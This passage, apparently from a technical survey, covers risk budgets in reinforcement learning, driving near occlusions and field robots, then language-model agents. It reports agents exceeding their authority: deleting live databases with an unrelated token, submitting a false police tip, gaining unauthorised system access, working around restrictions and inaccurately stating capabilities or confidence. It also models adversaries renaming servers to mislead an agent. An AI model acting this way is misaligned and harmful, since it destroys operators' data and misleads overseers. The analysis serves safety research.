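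Sauté RL deducts actual costs from the budget instead of expected ones, which makes a large difference to the database agent. If destroying live data costs more than the whole budget, Sauté RL forbids deletion while there is any chance the data is live, as Haviv's rule does. But if the agent destroys live data without noticing, it receives no cost signal and continues as though its budget were intact.

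Tracking the remaining budget is also harder when outcomes are random. Brahmanage and Kumar allow an action only if some later behaviour would keep the expected future cost within the remaining budget. They point out that deducting actual costs enforces the limit only when outcomes are deterministic. Suppose the budget is 5 and an action has an equal chance of leading to no further cost or to an unavoidable further cost of 10. The action is allowed because its expected cost is 5, but in the bad case the agent has no permitted action left. They therefore track a different quantity in random settings.

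Limits on resources are easier to enforce than limits on risk. *Learning Multi-Timescale Interventions under Safety and Resource Constraints* (2025) blocks every action known to need more of a resource than is left, which guarantees the limit as long as doing nothing uses none of it. According to the paper, this does not work for collisions or other harms that depend on chance. *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints* (2026) writes the initial and remaining budgets into the text that an agent reads, and after every turn deducts the amount used. The agent can then adapt to the budget it has left, but somebody still has to decide how much each action uses, and there is no standard figure for the risk of a deletion.

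Partial observability adds the problem of memory, because the best action may depend on everything the agent has ever observed. Zaccaria, Jordan and colleagues (2026), in *Finite-Time Guarantees for Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability*, give the agent only its last $l$ actions and $l+1$ observations, and train it with a multiplier. They prove the first bounds for this setting that cover both lost reward and excess cost after a finite amount of training. If each new observation shrinks the influence of older information by a factor of at least $1-\kappa$, forgetting the rest changes the expected total reward or cost, discounted by a factor of $\gamma$ per step, by at most

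$$\frac{2(1-\kappa)^l}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

With $\kappa=0.5$ and $\gamma=0.9$, the agent needs to remember 11 actions to bring this error below 0.1, where the highest possible total is 10. In the test, a 7-by-7 grid with four actions and five possible observations, that would mean about $10^{15}$ different memories, far too many to store in a table. The experiments used shorter memories, and the longer of these gave better results.

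The bound on excess cost applies to the average over all the policies tried during training, so a very safe policy can offset a dangerous one, and the final policy has no guarantee of its own. The assumption about fading information also fails for the database agent. The server's identity never changes, so a name the agent read an hour ago still matters, but an agent that remembered only its last 11 actions might have forgotten it.

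### When the warning signal fails

A learned risk level offers little protection when its warning signal is wrong. Automatic Risk Adaptation, the adaptive drones and DRL-ORA all become less cautious when their warning signals are low. If the prediction error is zero, Automatic Risk Adaptation sets $\alpha=1$. If the networks in DRL-ORA all produce the same output and it doesn't change, every $\alpha$ has an equally stable score, and a random term in the selection rule favours the largest. The outputs could match because they are correct or because the networks all learned from the same misleading data.

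Partial observability makes such silent failures more likely, because the signals depend on what the agent observes rather than on the true state, which determines the danger. If a live server is named "staging", it may look exactly like the test servers the agent saw in training. The prediction error is then close to zero, and the agent deletes live data at its least cautious setting. Familiar dangers cause the same problem, because an agent that has often been close to a cliff will have a low prediction error there.

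Even a correct warning may not help if the agent has learned the wrong distribution of returns. Suppose the database agent never destroyed live data in training, and its worst deletions were only slow. Lowering $\alpha$ to 0.1 makes it focus on those slow deletions, which may still score better than asking a person. The learned distribution is also least reliable in unfamiliar situations, where the method requires the most caution.

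A safer design would respond to a strong warning with a fallback action, such as stopping to ask, instead of continuing with a smaller $\alpha$. The operator could also set a fixed limit on risk that the learned level can tighten but never loosen. Neither measure helps when the signal misses a danger. To cover that case, the surrounding software again has to run its own check that doesn't depend on what the agent has learned, here against a company list of live servers.

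## How do robots and vehicles adjust their risk in operation?

A robot or vehicle adjusts its risk by repeating a short loop, often many times a second. It estimates the current hazard from its sensors and from context such as the weather, then compares it with a tolerance. If the risk is too high, it changes its speed, distance or route. If no change is enough, it takes a fallback action, usually braking to a stop. Risk-Budget receding-horizon control, which ran on a real truck among virtual obstacles, uses the same loop, but its tolerance is the remaining balance of a risk budget that it updates as it runs. Most of the systems in this section have no such budget and apply the same tolerance to each new situation.

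### Assessing risk while the machine runs

Safety engineers traditionally assess a machine's risk before it goes on sale. They list the ways it could fail, assume the worst plausible surroundings for each failure, and set fixed rules that would be safe even then. Schneider, Reich and colleagues argue in *Dynamic Risk Management in Cyber Physical Systems* (2024) that such rules restrict automated machines too much in the many less dangerous situations. They want a machine to assess, as it runs, how dangerous the situation is and how well its own equipment can handle it.

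In one example from the literature, a hay baler controls the speed and steering of the tractor pulling it. The baler's manufacturer cannot know which tractor a farmer will use, so each machine carries a certificate listing what it can guarantee under which conditions. The baler can then set its maximum speed to match the tractor's guarantees.

*SINADRA* (Reich and Trapp, 2020) presents a framework for assessing the danger of a driving situation. Engineers first build a Bayesian network, a set of variables linked by conditional probabilities. During a drive, the software enters what the sensors detect about the road layout, light, weather and other road users, and the network returns a risk rating for each manoeuvre the vehicle might make. Earlier methods typically predicted other road users' behaviour from their observed motion. A network that includes the surroundings could rate passing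 a stopped bus as riskier near a school, even with no child in view.

Engineers still choose the network's structure and probabilities at design time, so a wrong probability will affect every drive. *ReSonAte* (2021) describes a similar method whose estimated collisions correlated strongly with observed ones in a driving simulator, but the estimates did not yet account for uncertainty about the state. Schneider and colleagues keep a simple, conventionally tested safety layer underneath the risk estimate, because nobody yet knows whether AI-based risk models can meet the usual standards of reliability.

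### A pedestrian behind a parked van

Suppose a car approaches a parked van that could hide a child. The sensors detect nobody, but the car's belief should still include some probability that a child is about to step out. *On Assumptions with Respect to Occlusions in Urban Environments* (Graubohm, Salem and colleagues, 2023) works out how slowly a car must go to avoid hitting someone who steps out this way. A simplified version of the problem shows how much that speed depends on the assumptions.

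Let $T$ be the time between the child's coming into view and reaching the car's path, $t_r$ the car's reaction time, and $a$ its braking deceleration. At speed $v$, the car needs a distance of $vt_r+v^2/2a$ to stop. If this is no more than $vT$, the car can always either stop short of the child or pass before the child arrives. The safe speed is therefore

$$v\le 2a\,(T-t_r)$$

Suppose a car brakes at 8 metres per second squared after a reaction time of 0.4 seconds, and a hidden child is 1.5 metres from its path. If the child walks at 5 km/h, the car can safely drive at 39 km/h. If the child runs at 10 km/h, the safe speed drops to 8 km/h. With a gap of 1 metre, the safe speed is 18 km/h for the walking child, and no speed is safe for the running child, who reaches the car's path before the brakes act. Euro NCAP, the European crash-test programme, uses a child who moves at 5 km/h, although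 Graubohm and colleagues note that even young children can run twice as fast. Both their model and the one used here ignore a child who runs into the side of the car.

These speeds are safe even if there is a child behind every van. A tolerance lets the car go faster where children are rare. Above the safe speed, each approach includes a short period when the car could neither stop nor pass in time, lasting $v/2a-(T-t_r)$ seconds. If children run out at a rate of $\lambda$ per second, the chance of a collision is about $\lambda$ times this period. Under a limit of $\Delta$ per van, the car may drive at

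$$v=2a\Big(T-t_r+\frac{\Delta}{\lambda}\Big)$$

Suppose the limit is one in a million and the gap is 1.5 metres. If a child runs out from behind such a van once an hour, as might happen outside a school, the permitted speed is still 8 km/h. It rises to 13 km/h if this happens once a day and to 43 km/h if it happens once a week.

If 3,000 cars each passed 1,000 vans a day and took the full allowed risk of one in a million of hitting a child at each van, they would hit about three children a day. The operator therefore has to set a risk budget for the whole fleet first and derive the limit per van from it.

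The rate $\lambda$ is hard to know. In *Pedestrian Emergence Estimation and Occlusion-Aware Risk Assessment for Urban Autonomous Driving*, Koç, Yurtsever and colleagues (2021) estimate the chance of a hidden pedestrian from visible clues, such as the number of people nearby and the distance to a crosswalk, and use it to choose among three driving speeds. However, they set each clue's weight by rules of thumb, so the estimate's accuracy depends on their judgement.

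### Edging forward to see

The car can also reduce its uncertainty by moving. Suppose there is a 1 percent chance that a child is in the hidden space, equally likely to be anywhere in it. If the car creeps forward until it has seen four fifths of the space and found nobody, the chance falls to 0.2 percent. Creeping 10 metres at 8 km/h takes 4.5 seconds, about 3 seconds longer than at 30 km/h, but the car can then speed up. Steering half a metre further from the van also raises the car's safe speed from 18 to 39 km/h in the case of a walking child. Looking benefits the car because its limit keeps it slow until it has looked, whereas the database agent under a loose running limit did better by not looking.

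A POMDP planner can find moves that improve the car's view on its own, because it accounts for what the car will see later. *Safe Occlusion-aware Autonomous Driving via Game-Theoretic Active Perception* (2021) notes that these planners can be less conservative than others but do not guarantee safety. With several parked vehicles, a position that reveals one hidden area may block the view of another. Gilhuly, Sadeghi and Smith (2024), in *Estimating Visibility from Alternate Perspectives for Motion Planning with Occlusions*, therefore map how much each position would reveal about all the hidden areas together.

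A view is useful only while it stays accurate, because a child can enter an empty gap a second after the car has checked it. *Active Visual Perception* (2025), a review, adds that the information must also be worth the time and computation it takes. It describes trials in which roadside laser scanners sent data to vehicles, which could reveal a hidden space without the car having to creep forward. The trials reduced delays in perception, but nobody has yet certified the safety of the whole chain from such a sensor to vehicle control.

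### Simulations and a real collision

*Safe Driving in Occluded Environments* (Wang, Jia and colleagues, 2025) tested a controller with an explicit risk tolerance in a driving simulator. A parked truck hid pedestrians who crossed the road at random times. The controller used a table built from earlier simulations to look up the probability of staying safe for the next 10 seconds. If that probability fell below the required level, the controller changed the car's acceleration to raise it. The car slowed down when it was far from the crossing, but past a certain point it sped up to get clear.

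The table shows the results for one starting position, with a required safety of 95 percent and 50 runs per controller.

| Controller | Runs without a collision | Travel time |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit tolerance | 98% | 23.5 s |
| Brakes at any hidden risk | 98% | 31.4 s |
| Always stops at the crossing | 96% | 28.8 s |
| Plans for the worst pedestrian movement | 90% | 29.2 s |
| Learned from expert driving | 70% | 19.1 s |
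| Holds a set speed | 74% | 9.3 s |

The controller with an explicit risk tolerance took less time than the other cautious controllers. But one collision in 50 runs is compatible with a true rate of up to about 9 percent, so the test could not confirm that the rate was within the 5 percent tolerance, and even 5 percent would be far too high for a real street. The worst-case planner had more collisions partly because its model of the car's own motion was too optimistic, although it allowed for the worst pedestrian behavior.

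A backup emergency brake also lets a car drive faster. In *Pedestrian Collision Avoidance System for Scenarios with Occlusions*, Schratter, Bouton and colleagues (2019) simulated a POMDP planner that slows the car near hidden areas, and tested it with and without a separate emergency brake. They could tune both versions to avoid every collision in the test scenarios, but the version with the brake kept a higher average speed because the planner did not have to prepare for every rare case itself.

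The same problem arose on a real road on January 23, 2026, when a driverless Waymo robotaxi hit a nine-year-old girl near a school in Santa Monica, California. The US National Transportation Safety Board published preliminary facts in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026). The girl got out of a car in a queue and crossed quickly between that car and a large SUV. The robotaxi was travelling at 17 mph in a 25 mph zone, about 40 feet past the end of a 15 mph zone. The girl reported minor injuries.

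According to Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026), its car braked to under 6 mph before hitting a girl near a school, and the company's model estimates that an attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph. This comparison covers only what happened after she appeared. NHTSA, the federal road-safety regulator, opened an investigation into whether the car had shown "appropriate caution" beforehand, given the school, the time of day and the children nearby (*Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school*, 2026).

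A rough calculation suggests that the earlier choice mattered. The distance a car needs to slow down is proportional to the difference between the squares of its initial and final speeds. That difference is $17^2-6^2=253$ for slowing from 17 to 6 mph, but only $15^2=225$ for stopping from 15 mph. At 15 mph, the same braking from the same point would have stopped the car before it reached her.

### Robots on rough ground

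STEP is a navigation system for robots on dangerous terrain, developed at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory and the California Institute of Technology. Fan, Otsu and colleagues (2021), in *STEP*, introduced it, and Dixit, Fan and colleagues (2023), in *STEP*, describe a later version. The robot divides the ground into a grid and scores each cell for hazards such as obstacles, steep slopes, sudden drops and slippery surfaces. It treats the combined score as normally distributed with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, which is larger where the sensors have few readings. With $\alpha$ as the worst fraction of outcomes, the CVaR of a cell is

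$$\mu+\sigma\,\frac{\varphi\big(\Phi^{-1}(1-\alpha)\big)}{\alpha}$$

where $\varphi$ is the density of the standard normal distribution and $\Phi$ its distribution function.

Suppose a pile of rubble in clear view has a mean score of 0.4 and a standard deviation of 0.05, while a patch of ground hidden around a corner has a mean and standard deviation of 0.2. At $\alpha=0.9$, the rubble scores 0.41 and the hidden patch 0.24, so the robot chooses the hidden patch. At $\alpha=0.1$, they score 0.49 and 0.55, so it chooses the rubble. If a closer look reduces the patch's standard deviation to 0.05 without changing its mean, the patch's score at $\alpha=0.1$ falls to 0.29. Like the car beside the van, the robot can lower its estimated risk by getting a better view.

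STEP treats cells above a maximum risk score as obstacles and limits the robot's speed in risky areas. If it finds no good plan, it uses the best collision-free manoeuvre from a stored set, or brakes if there is none. Braking does not help a robot that is already trapped on dangerous ground, so STEP then picks a nearby safe goal and raises the maximum score until it finds a way out. Raising the limit resembles the moving threshold in ConstrainedZero, but is easier to defend as a safety measure because staying put may end the mission.

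Fan and colleagues ran 50 simulations on random maps, and the robot took longer, safer routes under the cautious settings. The simulated robot always knew its exact position. In real trials, wheeled and four-legged robots used STEP in an abandoned subway, a lava tube, a limestone mine and the final of the DARPA Subterranean Challenge, a robot competition run by the US defence research agency. In one test, the team forced a wheeled robot into a dangerous tilt on a pile of rubble, and it backed out the way it had come.

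Dixit and colleagues report that the robots crossed difficult ground in the competition, but give no success rates or field comparison with another planner. The trials are good evidence that a robot can calculate CVaR fast enough to navigate real terrain, but weak evidence about how many accidents this prevents. The score is also a weighted mixture of hazards, so an operator would need further tests to translate a limit on it into a repair bill or a probability of falling.

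### What these methods depend on

Vehicles and robots have a fairly short list of hazards, such as collisions, falls and getting stuck, but the list can have gaps. *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones* (Miller, 2026) reports a recall that followed several incidents in which Waymo cars drove past ramp closures into construction sites. *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (Claims Journal, 2026) reports that NHTSA opened a recall query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles in November 2026. STEP does not predict moving obstacles, so a robot using it cannot plan to avoid falling debris.

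Engineers can also test sensors and motion models to find out where they stop working. One of STEP's wheeled robots has 10 centimetres of clearance under its body. Detecting a step of that height from 100 metres away would require an estimate of the robot's orientation accurate to within 0.06 degrees. STEP therefore adjusts its detection thresholds with distance to avoid false alarms from unreliable readings.

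A fallback has to be safe in the situation where the machine uses it. A car that stops in a fast traffic lane to avoid a collision may cause one. During a power outage in San Francisco in December 2025, stopped robotaxis blocked streets. Handing control to a person can also fail, because a driver who has stopped watching the road may need more time to understand the situation than the car's sensors can provide.

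An aircraft in flight cannot stop. Airliners carry a collision-avoidance system called TCAS, which tells the pilots to climb or descend and coordinates with the other aircraft so that the two move apart. Its successor, ACAS X, selects this advice from tables that engineers compute in advance using a probabilistic model of aircraft motion. Extensive testing is practical because there are few possible manoeuvres. ConstrainedZero's aircraft test used a similar task, though only in simulation.

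Aviation also has numerical targets for equipment failures. Certification guidance for large aircraft generally requires that any failure that would be catastrophic be expected no more than about once in a billion flight hours. Rules for automated cars are less complete. Graubohm and colleagues examine an EU regulation that requires a car to slow by at least 20 km/h before it hits a pedestrian who steps out from a hidden area. They think this is physically impossible in some cases, and the regulation does not specify how fast a car may approach the hidden area.

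The regulation also requires a car to avoid hitting a crossing pedestrian only if a minimum time remains before the collision. That minimum rises with the car's speed, so a faster car is responsible for avoiding fewer collisions. Graubohm and colleagues argue that developers should not decide such assumptions alone, because they determine how much risk pedestrians bear.

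## What changes when the agent acts through software?

Engineers who limit a robot's risk can usually list its hazards, test its sensors and give it a brake. A language-model agent that acts through software often lacks these advantages. In 2026 several such agents destroyed live data, much as the agent in the running example might.

### Three incidents

On April 24, 2026, a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company whose software handles reservations and payments for car rental businesses. The company's founder, Crane, described the incident that weekend in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*. The agent, Cursor running the model Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in a test environment when it found that a login credential didn't match. It tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's hosting provider. To do so,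 it searched for an access token, found one in a file unrelated to its task, and sent a single command. Within nine seconds, the command had deleted the live data and the backups stored in the same volume.

When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the test environment. This is weak evidence of what led to the command, because a language model can produce a plausible explanation whether or not it is true. But the agent could have made the checks it listed, such as looking up whether the test and live environments shared the volume, reading Railway's documentation, or asking Crane. Eleven days earlier, another customer had reported in *Postgress volume lost* (antjanlaban, 2026) that they had deleted the wrong volume with the same command. A Railway employee replied by quoting the documentation, which warned that the command would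 "permanently delete the volume and all its data."

Even that warning turned out to be too strong. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Crane still didn't know whether Railway could recover the data. On April 27 he confirmed that it had, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026). A planner that needed to know in advance how much damage the deletion would do couldn't have found out even from the provider's own staff.

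The July 2026 case is even closer to the running example. A developer gave Claude Opus 5 direct access to the live database of a personal project and let it repair the database's structure by itself. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1676* (2026) includes part of a post in which the developer complains that the agent wiped everything within ten minutes. The agent had run a command from Prisma, a database tool, that compares two versions of a database's structure. Prisma does this using a scratch copy called a shadow database, which it erases at the start of every run. The agent gave the live database's address as the shadow's. Antipov (2026) reports in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»* that the command reset all 22 tables, and that two of them disappeared completely because the agent was working from outdated files that didn't include them. The developer later recovered or rebuilt most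 of the content.

The agent was already connected to the live database, so comparing that database's address with the one given for the scratch copy would have exposed the mistake. Madden (2026) points out in *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database* that Prisma's documentation warns against using the same address for both. The agent may have mistaken the live database for a scratch copy, or it may have known the database was live but not that a command for comparing structures would erase it. Looking up the server's name would help only with the first mistake.

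In the third incident, very little was hidden. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes several cases in which Claude models took actions on real websites that they should not have. In one, Anthropic had Claude Haiku 4.5 invent and perform example tasks on randomly selected web pages. On July 18 the model reached a police page about an unsolved murder in Philadelphia and submitted a tip claiming it might have seen someone "matching the description", although the site contained no description. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes the instructions, which ruled out logins, new accounts, personal data, purchases and anything destructive, but not form submissions.

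The model could see the page and had no information about the murder. It apparently treated a real form as part of an exercise. Filling in the form without submitting it would have been enough for an example task. Anthropic judged that all the cases it had found had minimal real-world impact.

### How often do agents exceed their authority?

Published incidents don't show how common such behaviour is. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured it in a test environment. The researchers, from Northeastern University, Carnegie Mellon and the University of North Carolina, turned 44 documented cases of agents going beyond a user's instructions into 286 tasks, some based directly on a case and most of them variations. Each task has an instruction, completion criteria and a list of actions the user has not authorised. In one task, the agent may read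 a programming forum to diagnose an error but may not post there from the user's account.

The agent could always finish the task by permitted means, but the environment did not block the unauthorised actions. A simulated user answered questions but never volunteered anything. Zhang and colleagues ran every task with four models, at two levels of reasoning effort, in three agent programs, for a total of 6,864 runs.

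The agents took at least one unauthorised action in 19.2 percent of runs, with rates from 10.5 to 26.6 percent across the 24 combinations of model, effort and program. More reasoning made almost no difference overall, with a rate of 19.3 percent at low effort and 19.1 percent at high effort. In matched pairs of tasks, the rate was 17.9 percent when the unauthorised action would directly harm safety or privacy and 20.8 percent when it would not, a difference that could be due to chance. An agent that kept to a risk budget would hold back much more when harm was possible.

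Zhang and colleagues built every task around a situation that had already led an agent astray, or a variation of one. Ordinary work probably has fewer such situations, so their results don't support their conclusion that a user who delegates five tasks can expect an agent to overstep in one of them. But the agents may also have overstepped in ways the study missed, because it counted only unauthorised actions listed in advance and its tasks were short.

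Agents that asked the user something before finishing overstepped in 14.0 percent of runs, compared with 21.6 percent for the rest. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for the model, the program, the effort and the type of task. This doesn't prove that asking makes an agent more careful, since the same disposition could lead an agent both to ask and to avoid overstepping. Users' complaints suggest that agents ask too little. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026), which classifies failures reported by users, counts 276 reports of agents taking consequential or hard-to-reverse steps without permission and 81 of agents asking when they should have gone ahead. People are probably more likely to report a lost database than a needless question, so the true ratio may be smaller.

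### Do the planners' assumptions hold?

A chance constraint requires a defined failure event. The database example has one, but open-ended tasks don't, because nobody can list every harmful outcome in advance. Anthropic's list of prohibitions was sensible but left out the police form. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) describes a coding agent that responded to a rejected contribution by researching the project's maintainer and publishing a post that accused him of discrimination. Few designers would have thought to forbid that. Designers could define failure as anything the user hasn't authorised, but a planner can't compute the probability of that until somebody specifies what it includes. Zhang and colleagues had to write that specification separately for each task.

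Planners also need a model of what each action does. The assumption that they have one is weaker in software, but it still partly holds. A command is more predictable than a tyre on a wet road, since it does the same thing whenever the conditions are the same, but there are a great many commands and conditions. At Railway, a customer who deleted a volume through the website had 48 hours to undo it, while the same deletion sent by a program took effect at once. The company removed that difference within days of the PocketOS incident, which would have made an accurate model of the command out of date. Engineers can model a few well-documented commands and keep the models current, but they can't do this for everything an agent might type.

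The error rates of an agent's observations are harder to measure than those of a robot's sensors. A company could count how often its staff misname live servers, but the figure may change with the next reorganisation and is of little use to another company. Sometimes the false observation comes from the operator. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four tests in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. The models' instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the open internet. Software can also provide more reliable observations than a laser scanner can. If a company keeps an accurate register of its servers, an agent can be almost certain which server it is dealing with by looking up the server's unique identifier. The assumption that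 error rates are known is therefore weaker for software agents, but a designer can often restore it by giving the agent a better source.

The assumption of a bounded set of actions fails unless someone enforces the bound. Crane had created the token to manage web domains and did not know that it could also delete live data. A planner based on his understanding would not have listed deletion as a possible action, so it could not have assigned deletion a risk. Ordinary users can be even less sure of what an agent can access. In a case from *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, Snapchat's chatbot told a user that it had no access to their location, then named the nearest McDonald's.

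A fallback action is often easier to provide in software than on the road, because most databases stay as they are while an agent waits for an answer. But stopping works only before the damage is done, and a deletion can take seconds. In *Critical Bug Report*, a user describes stopping a command run by an agent based on Gemini 3.1 Pro and then finding the whole database empty. Agents also may not use the fallback they have. *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved homicide* (Anderson, 2026) reports that Anthropic attributes most of the behaviour in its October report to "persistence", in which Claude works around a restriction when it can't complete a task as given. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, agents consulted the user before finishing in only 31.8 percent of runs. The surrounding software therefore has to be able to stop the agent without its cooperation.

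The assumption that failures are independent also no longer holds, since copies of one model can make the same mistake. Adding up the risks of separate steps doesn't require this assumption, but calculating how much a backup or other second line of defence reduces the risk does. Suppose a deletion has a 0.05 chance of hitting live data, and the backup fails one time in a hundred. The chance of losing the data for good is 0.0005 if the failures are independent, but it is still 0.05 if the backup is in the volume that the command deletes.

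The last assumption, that no adversary shapes the observations, fails whenever an agent reads text that strangers can write. In the running example, the agent deletes only if the server's name reads "test", and a live server has a 0.1 chance of showing that name. Suppose an attacker who wants the data destroyed can rename a fraction $a$ of the live servers. The plan's risk becomes

$$0.05\times(0.1+0.9a)$$

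This exceeds a budget of 0.01 once $a$ is above about 0.11. If the attacker can rename every live server, the risk is 0.05, the same as if the agent had never checked the name. The name is therefore useful as evidence only if attackers can't change it. Past error rates aren't a reliable way to estimate $a$, because attackers choose their targets and can change their methods when a check starts to work.

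Agents are also easy to influence. *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (2026) tested how 16 models responded to requests in their surroundings that appeared to come from someone with authority. When the supposed sender was a family or household member, the models acted on the request without the user's permission in 40.3 percent of cases on average. Protecting agents from attackers would not address ordinary pressures, which may cause trouble more often than attacks do. In matched tasks, Zhang and colleagues found that agents overstepped in 23.5 percent of runs with ordinary pressures and 17.6 percent of runs with malicious instructions.

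### Removing risk instead of estimating it

Software engineers can copy a database, run a deletion on the copy, inspect the result and restore the original if something later goes wrong. A robot can't practise a turn on an exact copy of the street or undo a collision. Engineers also often don't need to know the probability of a mistake to limit the harm it could do. For example, an agent with read-only access can't delete live data, however wrong its belief is.

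Narrower permissions would probably have prevented the PocketOS deletion. Crane complained that Railway's tokens could not be limited at all. In Railway's own account, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab replies that the company already offered tokens restricted to one project or environment, but admits that its setup process didn't make the choice obvious. Both agree that this token had far more access than its purpose required. A token limited to the test environment should have made the deletion impossible, but a token for managing domains may need access to the live environment too. It would then also have to be limited by type of action, as Crane asked.

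Delay is another protection. Railway's *Undoable volume deletes* (2026) announced that deletions sent by programs could now also be reversed for 48 hours. Suppose the database agent has a 0.05 chance of deleting live data, somebody notices such a mistake in time with probability 0.9, and recovery then works with probability 0.99. The chance of permanent loss is

$$0.05\times(1-0.9\times0.99)\approx0.0055$$

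which is within a budget of 0.01. Nearly all the remaining risk comes from mistakes that nobody notices in time, so an automatic alert would help more than a better recovery system.

Toolmakers can also remove dangerous commands. Madden, who leads the team behind Prisma, argues that agents tend to override warnings that block their goal, especially when the error message names the option that bypasses the warning. His team's redesigned tool has no command for resetting a database and no shadow database. It also marks each database with the version of its structure, and a planned change will not run on a database whose version differs from the one the change was written for.

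The version marker would catch many wrong addresses, but not all. A test copy often has the same structure as the live database, in which case a change planned for one would pass the check on the other. Madden also concedes that no tool can stop an agent that holds full credentials from opening its own connection and running any command. His answer is a planned service that keeps the credentials away from the agent, rehearses each change on a copy of the live database, and can take a backup just before the real change. He is promoting his own company's product, but the idea doesn't depend on that product.

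A way to undo a mistake has to be in place before the mistake happens, and it may reverse only part of the damage. While PocketOS waited for Railway, it restored a backup that was three months old. Car rental customers arrived on Saturday morning, and the businesses had no record of their reservations. Restoring one system does not restore the others, so the separate payment system kept billing newer clients who were missing from the restored database. Railway later recovered the data, but Crane and his clients had already spent the weekend rebuilding bookings from emails and payment records.

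### Where undo ends

Deletion is unusually easy to reverse because the hosting company can keep the data. Undoing an action that affects people or organisations outside the operator's control requires their cooperation. A recipient may have read an email before the sender tries to recall it. A refund is a new payment, which the other side may refuse to make. An operator can replace a leaked password, but not a customer's medical history. In one of Zhang and colleagues' test runs, an agent found the right fix for a programming error but also published sensitive code on a forum. Removing the post would not remove any copies readers had made.

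The time limit for undoing an action can also expire before anyone discovers the error. Philadelphia police learned of the false murder tip only when Anthropic told them on October 7, 81 days after the model had submitted it, so a 48-hour undo period would have ended long before. The tip did no known harm because the website had marked it as spam, a safeguard that neither Anthropic nor the model controlled.

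An operator can delay irreversible actions by having the agent write drafts, prepare payments without sending them, and collect changes for a person to review. This suits work that can wait, but delay has its own risks. If the database agent must remove leaked passwords within the hour, a deletion that leaves a recoverable copy for 48 hours may not accomplish the task. The operator then wants the deletion to be irreversible, and has to be sure it's the right server before the deletion runs.

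Permissions set by type of action are also too coarse for much of this work. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) had participants supervise an agent through a scripted day of 18 actions, 11 necessary for the day's goals and 7 that went beyond them. It grouped the consequential actions into spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and reading private information. Spending, sending and deleting each included both necessary actions and ones that went too far. A ban on sending messages would have blocked some the user needed, while a general permission would have let the unwanted ones through. A person or a program still has to judge each of these actions before it happens.

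## Can a language-model agent tell how risky its next action is?

A program that checks each action against a risk budget needs to know how much of the budget the action would use. If the database agent reports a risk of 0.001 for a deletion whose true risk is 0.05, the program will allow the deletion under a budget of 0.01 and record no violation. The planners in earlier sections calculated each action's risk from a model of the world. A language-model agent usually has no such model, so the simplest source for a risk estimate is the agent's own stated confidence.

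### Predicting success

An agent is well calibrated if its stated probabilities match what happens. For example, it should succeed at about 70 percent of the tasks it rates at 70 percent. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues tested three models in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026), using 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of substantial changes to real software projects. One copy of a model did each task, and another copy estimated the first copy's chance of success before, during and after the attempt.

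| Model | Actual success | Estimate at 25% of the work | At 50% | At 75% | After finishing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Codex | 35% | 67% | 63% | 47% | 73% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 87% | 80% | 67% | 77% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 58% | 37% | 17% | 61% |

Almost all the estimates were too high, and Gemini's averaged 99 percent before the work began. Estimates fell during the work by about as much on tasks that succeeded as on tasks that failed, so the apparent growth in caution did little to distinguish the two. A risk budget needs estimates that make this kind of distinction. If 5 percent of an agent's deletions hit live data, the agent could report a risk of 0.05 for every deletion and be perfectly calibrated, yet be unable to tell a safe deletion from a dangerous one.

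When Kaddour and colleagues told the reviewing copy of each model to look for bugs, the average gap between stated and observed success rates fell from 0.42 to 0.30 for GPT and from 0.37 to 0.24 for Claude. For GPT, the instruction lowered all the estimates about equally, so a simple statistical correction worked better. A second opinion from another model would have helped little, because the models tended to make the same mistakes. In 87 percent of cases, all three made the same prediction before the work began about whether a task would succeed, but only 13 percent of those shared predictions were right. Newer models have since replaced all three.

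Training can improve calibration. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, trained a small model to report with every action the probability $c$ that the whole attempt would succeed. The reward included the term

$$1-(c-Y)^2$$

where $Y$ is 1 if the attempt succeeded and 0 if it failed. If the true probability is $p$, the expected value of this term is highest at $c=p$, so the model gains nothing by exaggerating. In a simulated household, the calibration error fell from 0.42 to below 0.12. From its first step, the trained agent could recognise which tasks it would probably fail, but it was much worse at telling a good attempt from a bad attempt at the same task. The database agent needs the second ability, because the same deletion is harmless on one server and ruinous on another. An error of 0.12 is also twelve times a budget of 0.01.

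### Predicting harm

The chance of failing at a task is different from the chance of doing harm. For example, a command that deletes the live database looks successful to the agent, while an agent that stops to ask may fail its task without hurting anyone.

Few studies have tested whether stated probabilities of harm are accurate. *NEXUS* (2026) scores an agent's plan on nine features, including the plan's length and whether it contains irreversible steps. On a benchmark of 428 synthetic cases, rescaling the scores to match the observed share of unsafe plans reduced calibration error by a factor of about 6.5. *ProbGuard* (2026) defines risk as the probability that a model's output will become unsafe if it continues, and estimates this by sampling many continuations. This works for text because sampled text has no effect until somebody reads it, but an operator would need a copy of the database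 to sample the results of a delete command.

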